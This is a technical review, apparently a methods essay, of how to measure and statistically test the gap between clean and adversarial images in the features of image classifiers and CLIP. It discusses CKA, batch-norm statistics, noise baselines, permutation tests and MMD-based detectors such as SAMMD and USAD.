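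CKA can also miss differences that affect the prediction. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, cite earlier work in which removing components closely tied to accuracy hardly changed CKA. They repeated their experiments with other similarity measures and found similar results. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) checked for the same problem when comparing robust networks with one another, and the other measures also agreed with CKA.

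### Cats, dogs and pooled classes

Pooling over classes causes a similar problem to pooling over channels. Suppose that half the images show cats and half show dogs, and that in one channel the cats have mean −1 and the dogs +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. An attack flips the sign of every value, so the network classifies cats as dogs and dogs as cats. The pooled values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.04 both before and after the attack. Their whole distribution is unchanged, so every distance between the pooled sets is zero, even though the mean within each class has moved by 2.

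Linear CKA doesn't detect the change in this case. Flipping all the signs preserves the similarities between images, so CKA is 1. The Euclidean distance within each pair would show the change, as would a class-by-class comparison.

Something like this may happen in practice. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that, after adversarial training, the feature distributions of clean and adversarial images matched closely, down to individual peaks. Some attacks still succeeded, and the paper's explanation is that they probably turn feature vectors into one another while staying within the clean distribution.

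Domain adaptation, which tries to transfer a model from one kind of data to another, has the same problem. A common method trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two domains apart, and trains the features so that it fails. According to *A Brief Review of Domain Adaptation* (2020), critics argue that a single discriminator matches only the pooled distributions and can align a class in one domain with a different class in the other. *Push Stricter to Decide Better* (2021) applied a remedy from this field, a discriminator that also takes account of the class, to adversarial training.

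A class-by-class comparison should group the adversarial images by their true label. Grouping them by predicted label would compare, for example, attacked cat images with clean dog images. That can be useful, but it measures something else, namely whether attacked images resemble ordinary members of the wrong class. Splitting by class leaves fewer images for each comparison, with 1,000 per class in the CIFAR-10 test set and only 50 in the ImageNet validation set.

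The right comparison depends on the claim being tested. A BN layer pools its batch over all classes, so pooled features are the right ones to compare when testing whether mixed statistics cause trouble. Testing whether a network represents clean and adversarial images alike requires comparing them by class or in pairs of a clean image and its adversarial version.

### The gap by depth

Cianfarani and colleagues measured linear CKA between clean images and their adversarial versions at every layer. They used 20-step PGD to attack a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and a ResNet-50 on two small subsets of ImageNet at ε = 4/255. In undefended networks, clean and adversarial images had very similar representations in the early layers (up to the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets). The similarity then fell to near zero by the final layer.

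In adversarially trained networks, CKA stayed high until roughly the last ten layers. Even so, the robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly and only 44.2% of attacked ones, so the attack changed a right answer to a wrong one on over 40% of the images.

This supports the objection that the 20 channels that Zhang and colleagues plotted came from too early a layer. At that depth, even undefended networks show little difference by this measure. (CKA ignores shifts in the mean, so it can't confirm that the means agree there.)

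Other measures give similar results for undefended networks. *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genome* (2018) found that the difference grew with depth under every attack tested, whether measured by a distance between feature maps or by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, saw a similar trend in two-dimensional maps of the features. The growth is not always steady, though. In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, the average distance fell between two neighbouring measuring points before rising again.

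The effect of adversarial training doesn't seem to depend on how the network learns its features. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) compared ordinary supervised learning with two forms of contrastive learning, in which a network learns which images belong together. With all three methods, clean and adversarial representations differed clearly after standard training and were much more alike after adversarial training.

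### Vision transformers and CLIP

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and mixes information between the tokens in a series of blocks. An extra token, CLS, summarizes the image. The standard design has no BN layers, so it has no stored μ and σ to plot. Recent studies mostly compare feature vectors directly.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) reports the cosine similarity between the CLS tokens in each of 500 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet images, for a transformer with layers numbered 0 to 11. The similarity was high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8, and dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11. Patch tokens followed a similar pattern, with 80% to 100% of them having a similarity above 0.8 in the early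 layers.

Similarity drops in the late layers partly because the attack changes the pixels until the final representation resembles that of a chosen target image, so that representation has to end up far from the original's. The high similarity in the early layers is more informative, because the attack's objective doesn't require it.

Small early differences can still matter. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In a standard CLIP, they replaced only the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, with the one from FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from 0% to 55.0% on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%. So most of the robustness came from the start of the network,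 before the differences have grown much.

A cosine similarity should be reported alongside the value for unrelated images. Nie and colleagues compared the first attention block's output for a plain white image with its output for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 in the standard CLIP and 0.95 in the robust one. In that block of the robust model, a similarity of 0.95 between a clean image and its adversarial version would mean very little, since a plain white image and a random image are, on average, just as similar.

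The CKA plots in the same paper compare the standard model with the robust models, and the largest difference appears in the first block. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for several fine-tuned versions of CLIP and finds the sharpest decline in layers 4 to 8. Both results describe how fine-tuning changes a network, not the gap between clean and adversarial images, though the plots look very similar to plots of that gap.

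*Beyond False Stability* (2026) measures how far adding random noise to an image moves CLIP's representation of it. In standard CLIP models, adversarial images moved slightly less than clean ones under weak noise and much more under strong noise. In FARE, with a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, clean and adversarial images moved by nearly the same amount at each noise strength, on average across eight datasets. This is consistent with the two groups occupying similar regions of feature space, as the paper notes, but they could also respond equally to noise and still lie far apart.

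### A gap that grows during fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a network trained on clean images and trains it further on adversarial ones for a few epochs (passes over the data). *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap grew, although one would expect it to shrink as the network becomes robust.

They measured the L∞ distance, which is the largest difference in any single feature, between the features of clean and adversarial images in the last hidden layer. Over 20 epochs, the distance tended to rise under all three existing methods they tested, although under one of them, ARREST, it fluctuated downwards at first. They report distances of 0.453 for ARREST, 0.236 for plain fine-tuning, and 0.212 for their own method, which tries to separate out and remove the features that the attack confuses.

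In these results, a smaller gap does not always go with greater robustness. ARREST had nearly twice the gap of plain fine-tuning, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at 46.23% against 45.48%. The 0.212 figure is also not quite comparable with the other two, because Zhou and colleagues took the adversarial features after an extra linear layer that the other methods lack.

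The finding seems to conflict with the high similarity that Cianfarani and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks, but L∞ distance depends on the overall scale of the features, while CKA does not. If a network doubled every feature in its last hidden layer and halved the weights applied to them, its predictions and CKA would stay the same, but the L∞ distance would double. Zhou and colleagues don't report the overall size of the features, so part of the growth could come from larger features. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between unrelated clean images at the same epoch would show whether it does.

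## Compare the gap with noise and other harmless changes

A distance between clean and adversarial features has no natural scale, because it depends on the formula and the overall size of the features. To judge whether a gap is large, a researcher has to compare it with the distances that the same formula gives for other pairs of image sets in the same network. Comparing two sets of clean images shows how much distance chance alone produces. Comparing clean images with harmlessly altered ones, such as photographs with a little random noise, shows how much distance a change can produce without causing the network to make errors.

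### The distance between two clean samples

Two random sets of clean photographs have slightly different statistics by chance. If a channel has a standard deviation of 1 and each image contributes one value, the means of two sets of 1,000 images typically differ by √(2/1000), or about 0.045. A measured shift of 0.06 would barely stand out from this noise. Averaging the distances over a layer's channels doesn't remove the noise, because distances can't be negative and chance differences in either direction raise the average.

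In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much BN statistics vary between batches, with and without noise. They picked a random layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and compared the mean and variance of different batches, averaging over 100 measurements. Two clean batches of different photographs had very similar statistics, as did two batches with Gaussian noise. A clean batch and a noisy one differed more, even when both contained the same photographs.

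### An early comparison in pixels

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) compared attacks with ordinary image changes on MNIST's handwritten digits. It measured distances between the images themselves, so its results concern pixels and not a network's features. Each value is an average over sets of 1,000 random images, and ε is on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so 0.07 is about 18/255 and 0.275 about 70/255.

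| Images compared with clean ones (Grosse and colleagues) | MMD | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Other clean images | 0.105 | 130.9 |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel changed | 0.100 | 130.7 |
| One-step attack, ε = 0.07 | 0.281 | 157.9 |
| Mirrored | 0.306 | 135.0 |
| One-step attack, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 214.0 |
| Blurred | 1.021 | 128.5 |
| Subsampled | 2.159 | 102.7 |

Measured by MMD, the weaker one-step attack shifted the distribution of digits slightly less than mirroring did, and blurring shifted it more than either one-step attack. The attack on the decision tree produced no shift above the noise floor.

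In the paper's table, blur raises MMD almost tenfold and slightly lowers the energy distance, although the text states that blur significantly increases only the energy distance. The energy distances are hard to interpret in any case, since blurred and subsampled digits come out closer to clean digits than other clean digits do. They still show why the floor matters, because without the first row, the weaker attack's 157.9 would look enormous.

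Comparing these changes with the attacks isn't fair, because nobody matched their sizes, and a mirrored 2 is no longer a proper 2. Grosse and colleagues meant the table only as a sanity check before a formal test.

### Random noise and an attack of the same size

Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of attacks and noise inside a network. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images only, and it classified 94.0% of clean test images correctly. Random noise of size 8/255 lowered its accuracy to 92.7%, and noise of size 16/255 lowered it to 86.6%. Adversarial perturbations of either size lowered it to 0%.

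They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the BN statistics of clean and altered images at 16/255, and found no significant difference between noise and the attack. This network had only one set of affine parameters, so the flaw in the 2019 plot can't affect the result. The network also had no resistance to the attack, unlike the adversarial branch in their layer-by-layer comparison.

The result is based on a plot, though, and the paper describes no statistical test behind the word "significant". It also doesn't give the distance between two clean samples. Without that baseline, the equal distances could also mean that the measure is barely sensitive to either change.

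Even taken at face value, the result doesn't quite refute the two-domain hypothesis. It puts adversarial images about as far from clean ones as noisy images are, and some researchers call noisy images a separate domain. Zhang and colleagues cite Benz and colleagues for this usage. Chaoning Zhang and In So Kweon co-wrote both papers, and the earlier one still accepted that clean and adversarial examples belong to two domains. If noisy images count as a separate domain, adversarial images could too. But the comparison counts against the idea that adversarial images are unusually distant from clean ones.

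### How equal distances can do unequal harm

It may seem odd that two changes of equal size shift the statistics equally when one costs 7 percentage points of accuracy and the other costs all of it. The difference lies in the direction of the change. In the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues considered, the attack moves every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign, so with 3,072 pixel values and weights that all have size m, the sum moves by 3,072 × εm. If every pixel moves by ε up or down at random instead, most of the movements cancel, and the sum typically moves by only

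√3,072 × εm ≈ 55 × εm

The aligned perturbation therefore moves the sum about 55 times as far as random signs of the same size.

The same square root appears in a theorem about whole classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier with d input values, noise in a random direction must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between classes is not too curved.

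Real networks come fairly close to this. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) considered a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image, where the noise has standard deviation 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier's nearest error is then only 0.23 from the clean image. If the image has 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Ford and colleagues tested the linear prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found it was close for most test images. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

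BN statistics barely reflect this difference in direction, because they average each channel over all images. In an invented example, a layer has 512 channels, and a classifier adds them up, with weights of equal size, to separate two equally common classes. The channels are independent within each class. In each channel, the classes have means of −0.1 and +0.1, and the overall standard deviation is 1. The attack moves every channel of every image by 0.3 towards the other class, while the noise moves each one by 0.3 up or down at random.

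| Images | Mean of a channel | Standard deviation of a channel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1.000 | 98.9% |
| With noise | 0 | 1.044 | 98.5% |
| Attacked | 0 | 1.015 | under 0.01% |

In any one channel, the attack raises the value for half of the images and lowers it for the other half, so the mean stays the same. Within a single image, however, all 512 shifts move the classifier's sum in the same direction. The attack therefore makes the classifier fail, even though it changes the statistics less than the noise does.

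Alignment is also limited in the early layers of a real network. In the usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18, a filter in the first layer takes only 27 pixel values as input, so an aligned perturbation can move its output at most about 5 times as far as random signs do (√27 ≈ 5.2). Many filters share the same input, and no single perturbation can align with all of them.

### When distance does predict error

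For ordinary image damage, BN statistics are much more informative. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts at five severities. For each corruption and severity, they computed the 2-Wasserstein distance between a ResNet-50's BN statistics on clean and corrupted images. They normalised the distance by the clean standard deviations, so that features with large values wouldn't dominate, and averaged it over the layers.

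The distance correlated well with the network's error, especially within one family of corruptions. A straight line fitted to one corruption predicted accuracy on that corruption to within 1 to 2 percentage points on average, but was off by an average of 5 to 15 points on other corruptions in the same family.

This relationship does not hold for attacks. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, noise and an attack gave similar distances, but accuracy was 86.6% under noise and 0% under attack. The distance can therefore rank the severity of one kind of damage, but it is unreliable for comparing different kinds.

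Replacing the stored statistics gives a similar contrast, since it helps with corrupted images but not with adversarial examples. When Schneider and colleagues gave the ResNet-50 the statistics of the corrupted images, its average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Benz and colleagues got a similar gain with batches of only 32 images, but when they did the same with adversarial examples, robustness fell. A shift in μ and σ therefore seems to cause a good part of the harm from noise and blur.

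### Measures that separate noise from attacks

Noise and attacks do leave different traces in the features, and other measures pick them up. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector that checks whether an image's features in different layers are consistent with one another. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, it flagged 4.46% of images with random noise of 8/255 and 86.79% of images from a one-step attack with the same ε. (The noisy set left out images whose predicted class had changed, which may favour the detector a little.)

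Yun and colleagues also compared altered images with their originals, layer by layer, and computed

growth = mean squared change in the next layer / mean squared change in this layer

They set a limit for each pair of neighbouring layers at three standard deviations above the mean growth for random crops, horizontal flips and noise. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 3.57% of the harmlessly altered images exceeded at least one limit, compared with 87.51% of the attacked images. On average, a single step between layers accounted for 70% of an attacked image's total growth.

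This is consistent with the similar distances that Zhang and colleagues found, because growth is a ratio. A flip already changes most pixels a lot, so its effect has little room to grow. An attack's effect starts small and grows unusually fast, but it can still end up no larger than a flip's.

The comparison may also depend on the layer. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) found that the disturbance from an attack increased layer by layer, and suggested that Gaussian noise mainly affects the low-level filters. Two changes could therefore have the same average distance over a whole network while one shifts the early layers and the other the late ones, so the distances for noise and attack are worth plotting separately for each layer.

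### Choosing a fair baseline

"Noise of the same size" is ambiguous. The budget ε limits the largest change to any pixel, but the variance that noise adds to a linear filter's output depends on the mean square of the changes. Two perturbations with the same ε can differ a lot in root-mean-square size. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the Euclidean size of four attacks, at ε = 8/255, on a defence that cleans CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model. The table converts these sizes to root-mean-square values on the 0–255 pixel scale.

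| Change | Largest change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs, ε = 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Uniform noise from −8 to 8 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 8 | no limit | 8.0 |
| Four attacks, ε = 8 | 8 | 4.7 to 5.5 |

A one-step attack moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, so noise that adds ε or −ε to each pixel at random matches it well. The four attacks in the table are closer to uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues don't specify their noise, so their comparison could overstate or understate the attack's effect relative to noise. For example, if they used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255, the noise was probably larger than the attack, and the equal distances would understate how strongly the attack shifts the statistics for its size.

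The simplest way to match both sizes is to reuse the attack's own perturbations. Randomly flipping the sign of each pixel's change preserves the largest change and the root-mean-square change, except where a pixel would leave the valid range. Adding each perturbation to a different photograph also preserves its spatial pattern. But some patterns fool a network on many images, so one has to measure the network's accuracy on the altered images to confirm that the changes are harmless.

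All the comparisons should contain the same amount of chance variation. One way to do this is to split the photographs in half, use the unaltered first half as the reference, and compare it with clean, noisy and attacked versions of the second half. If the attacked images came from the same photographs as the reference, much of the chance variation would cancel, and the distance between the two clean halves would be too high a baseline.

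Comparing the gap with only one harmless change is not enough, because an attack that looks exceptional beside noise can look ordinary beside pixelation. Yun and colleagues set a detection threshold to flag 5% of noisy images, and the same threshold flagged 65.6% of randomly cropped images and 54.3% of flipped ones. When they set it on all three changes together, it flagged between 4% and 6% of each. Their main detector, with a threshold set on clean images, also flagged 78.8% of pixelated photographs.

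The comparison should also include a robust network, because the two-domain hypothesis concerns networks trained on adversarial images. Zhang and colleagues ran their noise experiment on a network without any defence. They found distances near zero in the adversarial branch of their dual BN network, but they don't report the distance for noise in that branch.

Raw distances from the two networks would be hard to compare. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that the level of noise in features is hard to compare across architectures or training methods. Dividing each network's distance for the attack by its distance for noise largely avoids this problem, as long as both distances are well above the floor.

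## Test whether the two distributions differ

Any two sets of images will differ somewhat by chance, so the first step is to check whether the measured gap is larger than chance would usually produce. A two-sample test does this by assuming that the clean and adversarial images come from the same distribution (the null hypothesis), and rejecting that assumption if it would make a distance at least as large as the measured one very unlikely.

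### How a permutation test works

Most of the tests in this dispute estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the images:

1. Choose a statistic, a number that tends to grow as two sets become less alike. MMD and the other distances above all qualify.
2. Compute it for the clean set and the adversarial set.
3. Pool all the images, deal them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again. Repeat this R times.
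4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one, and compute p = (1 + count) / (R + 1).
5. Reject the null hypothesis if p is at most α, usually 0.05.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the labels "clean" and "adversarial" are arbitrary, and the original split is equivalent to another random shuffle. With R shuffles, the original statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 values, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This bound on the false-alarm rate holds for any number of shuffles, but with fewer than 19 the test can never reject at α = 0.05. With 100 shuffles, it rejects if at most four of them match or exceed the original statistic.

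A test's power is the probability that it rejects when the distributions differ. Suppose a channel has the values 1, 2 and 3 on three clean images and 4, 5 and 6 on three adversarial ones, and the statistic is the absolute difference between the means. There are 20 ways to split six images into two labelled sets of three. Only the original split and the one with the labels swapped give a difference as large as the original's, so p is 10% and the test doesn't reject, even though the two sets don't overlap. A failure to reject is therefore poor evidence that two distributions are the same, especially in small samples.

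Shuffling also assumes that the images are independent. If the adversarial images are made from the same photographs as the clean ones, much of the chance variation cancels in the original comparison but not in the shuffled ones, so the test can miss a real difference. Using different photographs for the two sets, or swapping labels only within each pair, avoids this problem.

Testing many channels separately produces false positives. With 512 channels and α = 0.05, about 26 tests reject by chance when nothing differs. One solution is to record the largest statistic over all channels each time the clean and adversarial labels are shuffled, and compare each channel's original statistic with those maxima.

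### Significance and size

If a channel has a standard deviation of 1 and an attack moves its mean by 0.06, a test of the difference between the means at α = 0.05 has the following power.

| Images of each kind | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The gap is the same in every row. Detecting a shift one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many images, so a million images of each kind would reveal a shift of 0.006 as reliably as 10,000 of each would reveal a shift of 0.06. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that some difference exists, but a very small p-value may only mean that the researcher had a lot of images.

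### Detection from pixels

Grosse and colleagues ran a formal test using MMD with a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, so their results again concern the data and not a network's features. They ran the test 200 times for each sample size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 runs rejected the null hypothesis. Clean samples passed about 95% of the time, as expected with α = 0.05.

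| Examples needed for detection (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST digits | Android apps | Blood serum data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Saliency-map attack, which changes few values | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | – |
| Attack on a decision tree | over 500 | 50 | 50 |

Some of these detections were easy. The one-step attack on MNIST had a budget of about 70/255, nearly nine times the usual 8/255. The Android app data are binary, but two of the attacks leave fractional values, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge are simple to spot.

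They also gave a theoretical argument that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution, since otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This holds within a class, because if a network recognises most ordinary cats and misclassifies most attacked ones, the two groups can't have the same distribution. The argument fails when all classes are pooled, as the example of the swapped cats and dogs showed.

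Their class-by-class tests fit this. Grouping the digits by true class halved the number of examples needed for the saliency-map attack, to 50, and made the decision-tree attack detectable with 50. (The paper's text recommends grouping by predicted class instead, but in its table the true class does at least as well in every case.)

Carlini and Wagner later ran the same kind of test on adversarial images and, according to Gao and colleagues, it usually found no difference. This shows only that the test, with that many images, had little power against those attacks, not that the distributions were the same.

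### Three repairs

Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and maximum perturbations from 6/255 to 20/255. They attributed it to the kernel, its width, and dependence among the adversarial images.

A Gaussian kernel on pixels is a crude measure of similarity. Two unrelated photographs differ far more in their pixels than an attack changes either of them, so the perturbation gets lost. Gao and colleagues replaced this kernel with

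k(x, y) = [(1 − c) · s(x, y) + c] · q(x, y)

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features from the classifier's last hidden layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and c is a number between 0 and 1. With s alone, MMD would be zero for any two sets of images with the same distribution of features. Adding c and q ensures that it is zero only if the images have the same distribution too. Strictly, then, a rejection concerns the images as well as their features, and a researcher interested only in the features should leave out q.

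The second repair was to tune the kernel. For a large sample of n images, the power of the test is approximately

Φ( √n · MMD² / σ − r / (√n · σ) )

where Φ is as before, r is the rejection threshold and σ measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies between samples. As n grows, the first term dominates. Gao and colleagues therefore chose c and the two kernel widths to maximise MMD²/σ. They did this on 500 images of each kind and ran the test on others, since tuning and testing on the same images would fit the kernel to noise and cause false alarms. A tuned MMD is a poor measure of size, though, because each attack gets its own kernel and the resulting values are not on one scale.

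The third repair concerned the threshold. Gao and colleagues built two sets of dependent adversarial images, one by attacking the network's own training images and the other by attacking each test image four times. A dependence score was at most 14% higher than for clean images, but the false-alarm rate of a shuffled test still rose above 5%. They replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms in the MMD by random weights. Each weight partly repeats the one before:

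W(t) = e^(−1/l) · W(t − 1) + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · noise

Neighbouring images then get similar weights, so the resampled values retain some of the dependence between neighbours. The parameter l controls how much they retain. Gao and colleagues chose l = 0.2 because it brought the false-alarm rate on clean images closest to 5%. But at that value each weight keeps less than 1% of the previous one (e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007), so the procedure hardly accounts for dependence between neighbours. For measuring a gap, it is simpler to avoid this dependence by attacking each image only once and using images that the network has not trained on.

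With all three repairs, the test (called SAMMD) detected every attack better than the alternatives it was compared with on sets of 500 images. *USAD* ran SAMMD again with only 50 adversarial images per test, on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Power of SAMMD, 50 images | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 19% | 68% | 100% | 5% | 40% | 100% |
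| PGD | 19% | 83% | 99% | 9% | 45% | 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 15% | 48% | 95% | 6% | 49% | 95% |
| AutoAttack | 16% | 99% | 100% | 11% | 95% | 100% |

At 8/255, the budget of many robustness studies, 50 images are nearly always enough. At 1/255 on ImageNet, the test rejects attacked images little more often than it would reject clean ones. (These figures are rougher than they look. For PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, another table in the paper gives 56% instead of 83% for what appears to be the same setting.)

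### Testing the spread of the features

*USAD* is mainly about smaller samples. In one of its experiments, the power of MMD on features fell from 91% with 100 adversarial images to 78% with 50 and 59% with 20. In the paper's plots of clean and adversarial batches, the MMD values overlapped heavily, but the feature variances separated clearly and were higher for the adversarial images. *USAD* therefore proposes two statistics that respond to differences other than a shift in position.

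The first, variance discrepancy, uses a Gaussian kernel on the features of the last hidden layer. Every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the variance of a set is

V = 1 − average similarity between two different images in the set

and the statistic is the squared difference (V_clean − V_adv)². If two clean images have an average similarity of 0.60 and two adversarial images 0.50, the variances are 0.40 and 0.50 and the discrepancy is 0.01. This needs only one number from each set, which is easier to estimate from a few images than a comparison of whole distributions.

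However, this discrepancy ignores position completely. If an attack added the same vector to the features of every image, the distances among the adversarial images would stay the same and the discrepancy would be zero, however long the vector.

The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how an image's features react to noise. It adds weak Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1/255) to each image 200 times and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features, which shows how far the features move and in which directions. An MMD then compares the matrices of the clean images with those of the adversarial ones. The idea is that an attack tends to leave an image close to a boundary between classes, where small changes have more effect. Two sets of images could have the same features and still react differently to noise.

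A combined test weights the two statistics by how they vary and correlate between clean samples, and sets its threshold using 100 shuffles. The next table shows the power of each test against PGD at 4/255, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MMD-DUAL is a version of MMD that can combine several kernels and uses two here.

| Adversarial images | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29% | 49% | 83% |
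| MMD-DUAL | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbation covariance | 49% | 83% | 100% |
| Feature variance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined test | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The variance test does very well here. But MMD-DUAL also does far better than SAMMD, so part of SAMMD's weakness comes from its single kernel rather than from MMD itself.

The paper doesn't give full results for batches of 10 across attacks and budgets. With 50 images, the combined test had the following power on the same two networks.

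| Power of the combined test, 50 images | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 81% | 84% | 99% | 14% | 31% | 97% |
| PGD | 66% | 93% | 100% | 22% | 81% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 53% | 85% | 100% | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| AutoAttack | 30% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it detected every attack in every trial, even at 1/255.

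How easily a test detects an attack doesn't show how much harm the attack does. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, the one-step attack is the easiest of the four in the table to detect and AutoAttack is the hardest. *USAD* reports that the change in V in these tests averaged 0.140 for the one-step attack and 0.046 for AutoAttack, on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't report the change between two clean batches, which would also differ a little, so the change due to AutoAttack may be less than 0.046.

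Attacks can also narrow the spread, as Wang and colleagues found in an adversarially trained network. They measured different features, so the two findings are compatible, and *USAD* allows for a change in either direction. The variance test's detection rate depends on the network. With 50 images per trial, it detected PGD at 4/255 in 100% of trials on the ResNet-18 but only 32% on a 28-layer Wide ResNet.

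### Attacks that hide the difference

An attacker who knows the test can optimise images to raise the network's loss while keeping the test statistic small. When *USAD* tried this against the variance test at 4/255, the test's power fell from 100% to 19% with 10 images, and was 61% with 50. The combined test did much better, with 82% power at 10 images and essentially 100% at 20.

Gao and colleagues had tried something similar against a version of their test with fixed parameters. The full test detected the resulting images, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack.

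So hiding has a drawback, but an attack can fool a network while changing the spread of its features much less than ordinary PGD does. The size of a measured gap therefore depends partly on the attack algorithm. A gap that one attack produces may shrink under another with the same budget, so a claim about "adversarial images" in general needs evidence from more than one attack.

Mixing in clean images also weakens the signal. According to *USAD*, halving the share of adversarial images in a batch roughly quadruples the effective sample size needed, where

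effective sample size = nm / (n + m)

for n clean reference images and m images under test. With 100 reference images, the effective size can never exceed 100, however many images the researcher tests. When a tenth of the batch was adversarial, raising m from 50 to 1,000 increased the combined test's power from 65% to 96%. At 1%, its power stayed close to the false-alarm rate. For measuring a gap, this is a reason to use pure sets of similar size, and to leave out attacked images that hardly changed only if the claim concerns successful attacks.

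### Harmless shifts also cause rejections

A two-sample test cannot distinguish an attack from other changes in the data. Its null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, so new lighting, another camera or a different mix of classes might also lead to rejection if it changes the properties that the test measures. *USAD*, for example, raised false alarms on CIFAR-10.1. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean batches, the perturbation test flagged 7.8% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and the variance test flagged 9.8%.

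In the same experiment, the perturbation test still caught 99.6% of the PGD batches at 4/255, and the variance test 99.9%, when the threshold was raised until only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches exceeded it. By either statistic, the attack moved the features further than the change from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 did. That isn't a very demanding comparison, since CIFAR-10.1 differs only slightly from CIFAR-10. The paper has no such comparison for random noise, blur or cropping, and the perturbation test in particular might well respond to images that already contain noise.

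### What the tests support

In its weakest sense, "two domains" means that clean and adversarial images don't follow exactly the same distribution. The tests leave little doubt about this, at least for the last hidden layer of networks without adversarial training. They rejected equality for several attacks, four image datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of digit images), and both convolutional networks and a transformer. There is much less evidence about networks trained to resist attacks. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on clean images only, and *USAD*, which used pretrained networks, mentions no adversarial training.

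It is harder to tell from a test whether the distributions are far apart, but the number of images it requires gives some indication. Suppose a test compares the mean of a single number and rejects 99% of the time with 10 images of each kind. The two means must then differ by about 1.9 standard deviations, which is a lot. But the number can be a sum over many channels, where small shifts add up, and 1,000 independent shifts of 0.06 standard deviations are enough. A test can therefore succeed with 10 images of each kind even when the channel means and variances that BN uses change very little.

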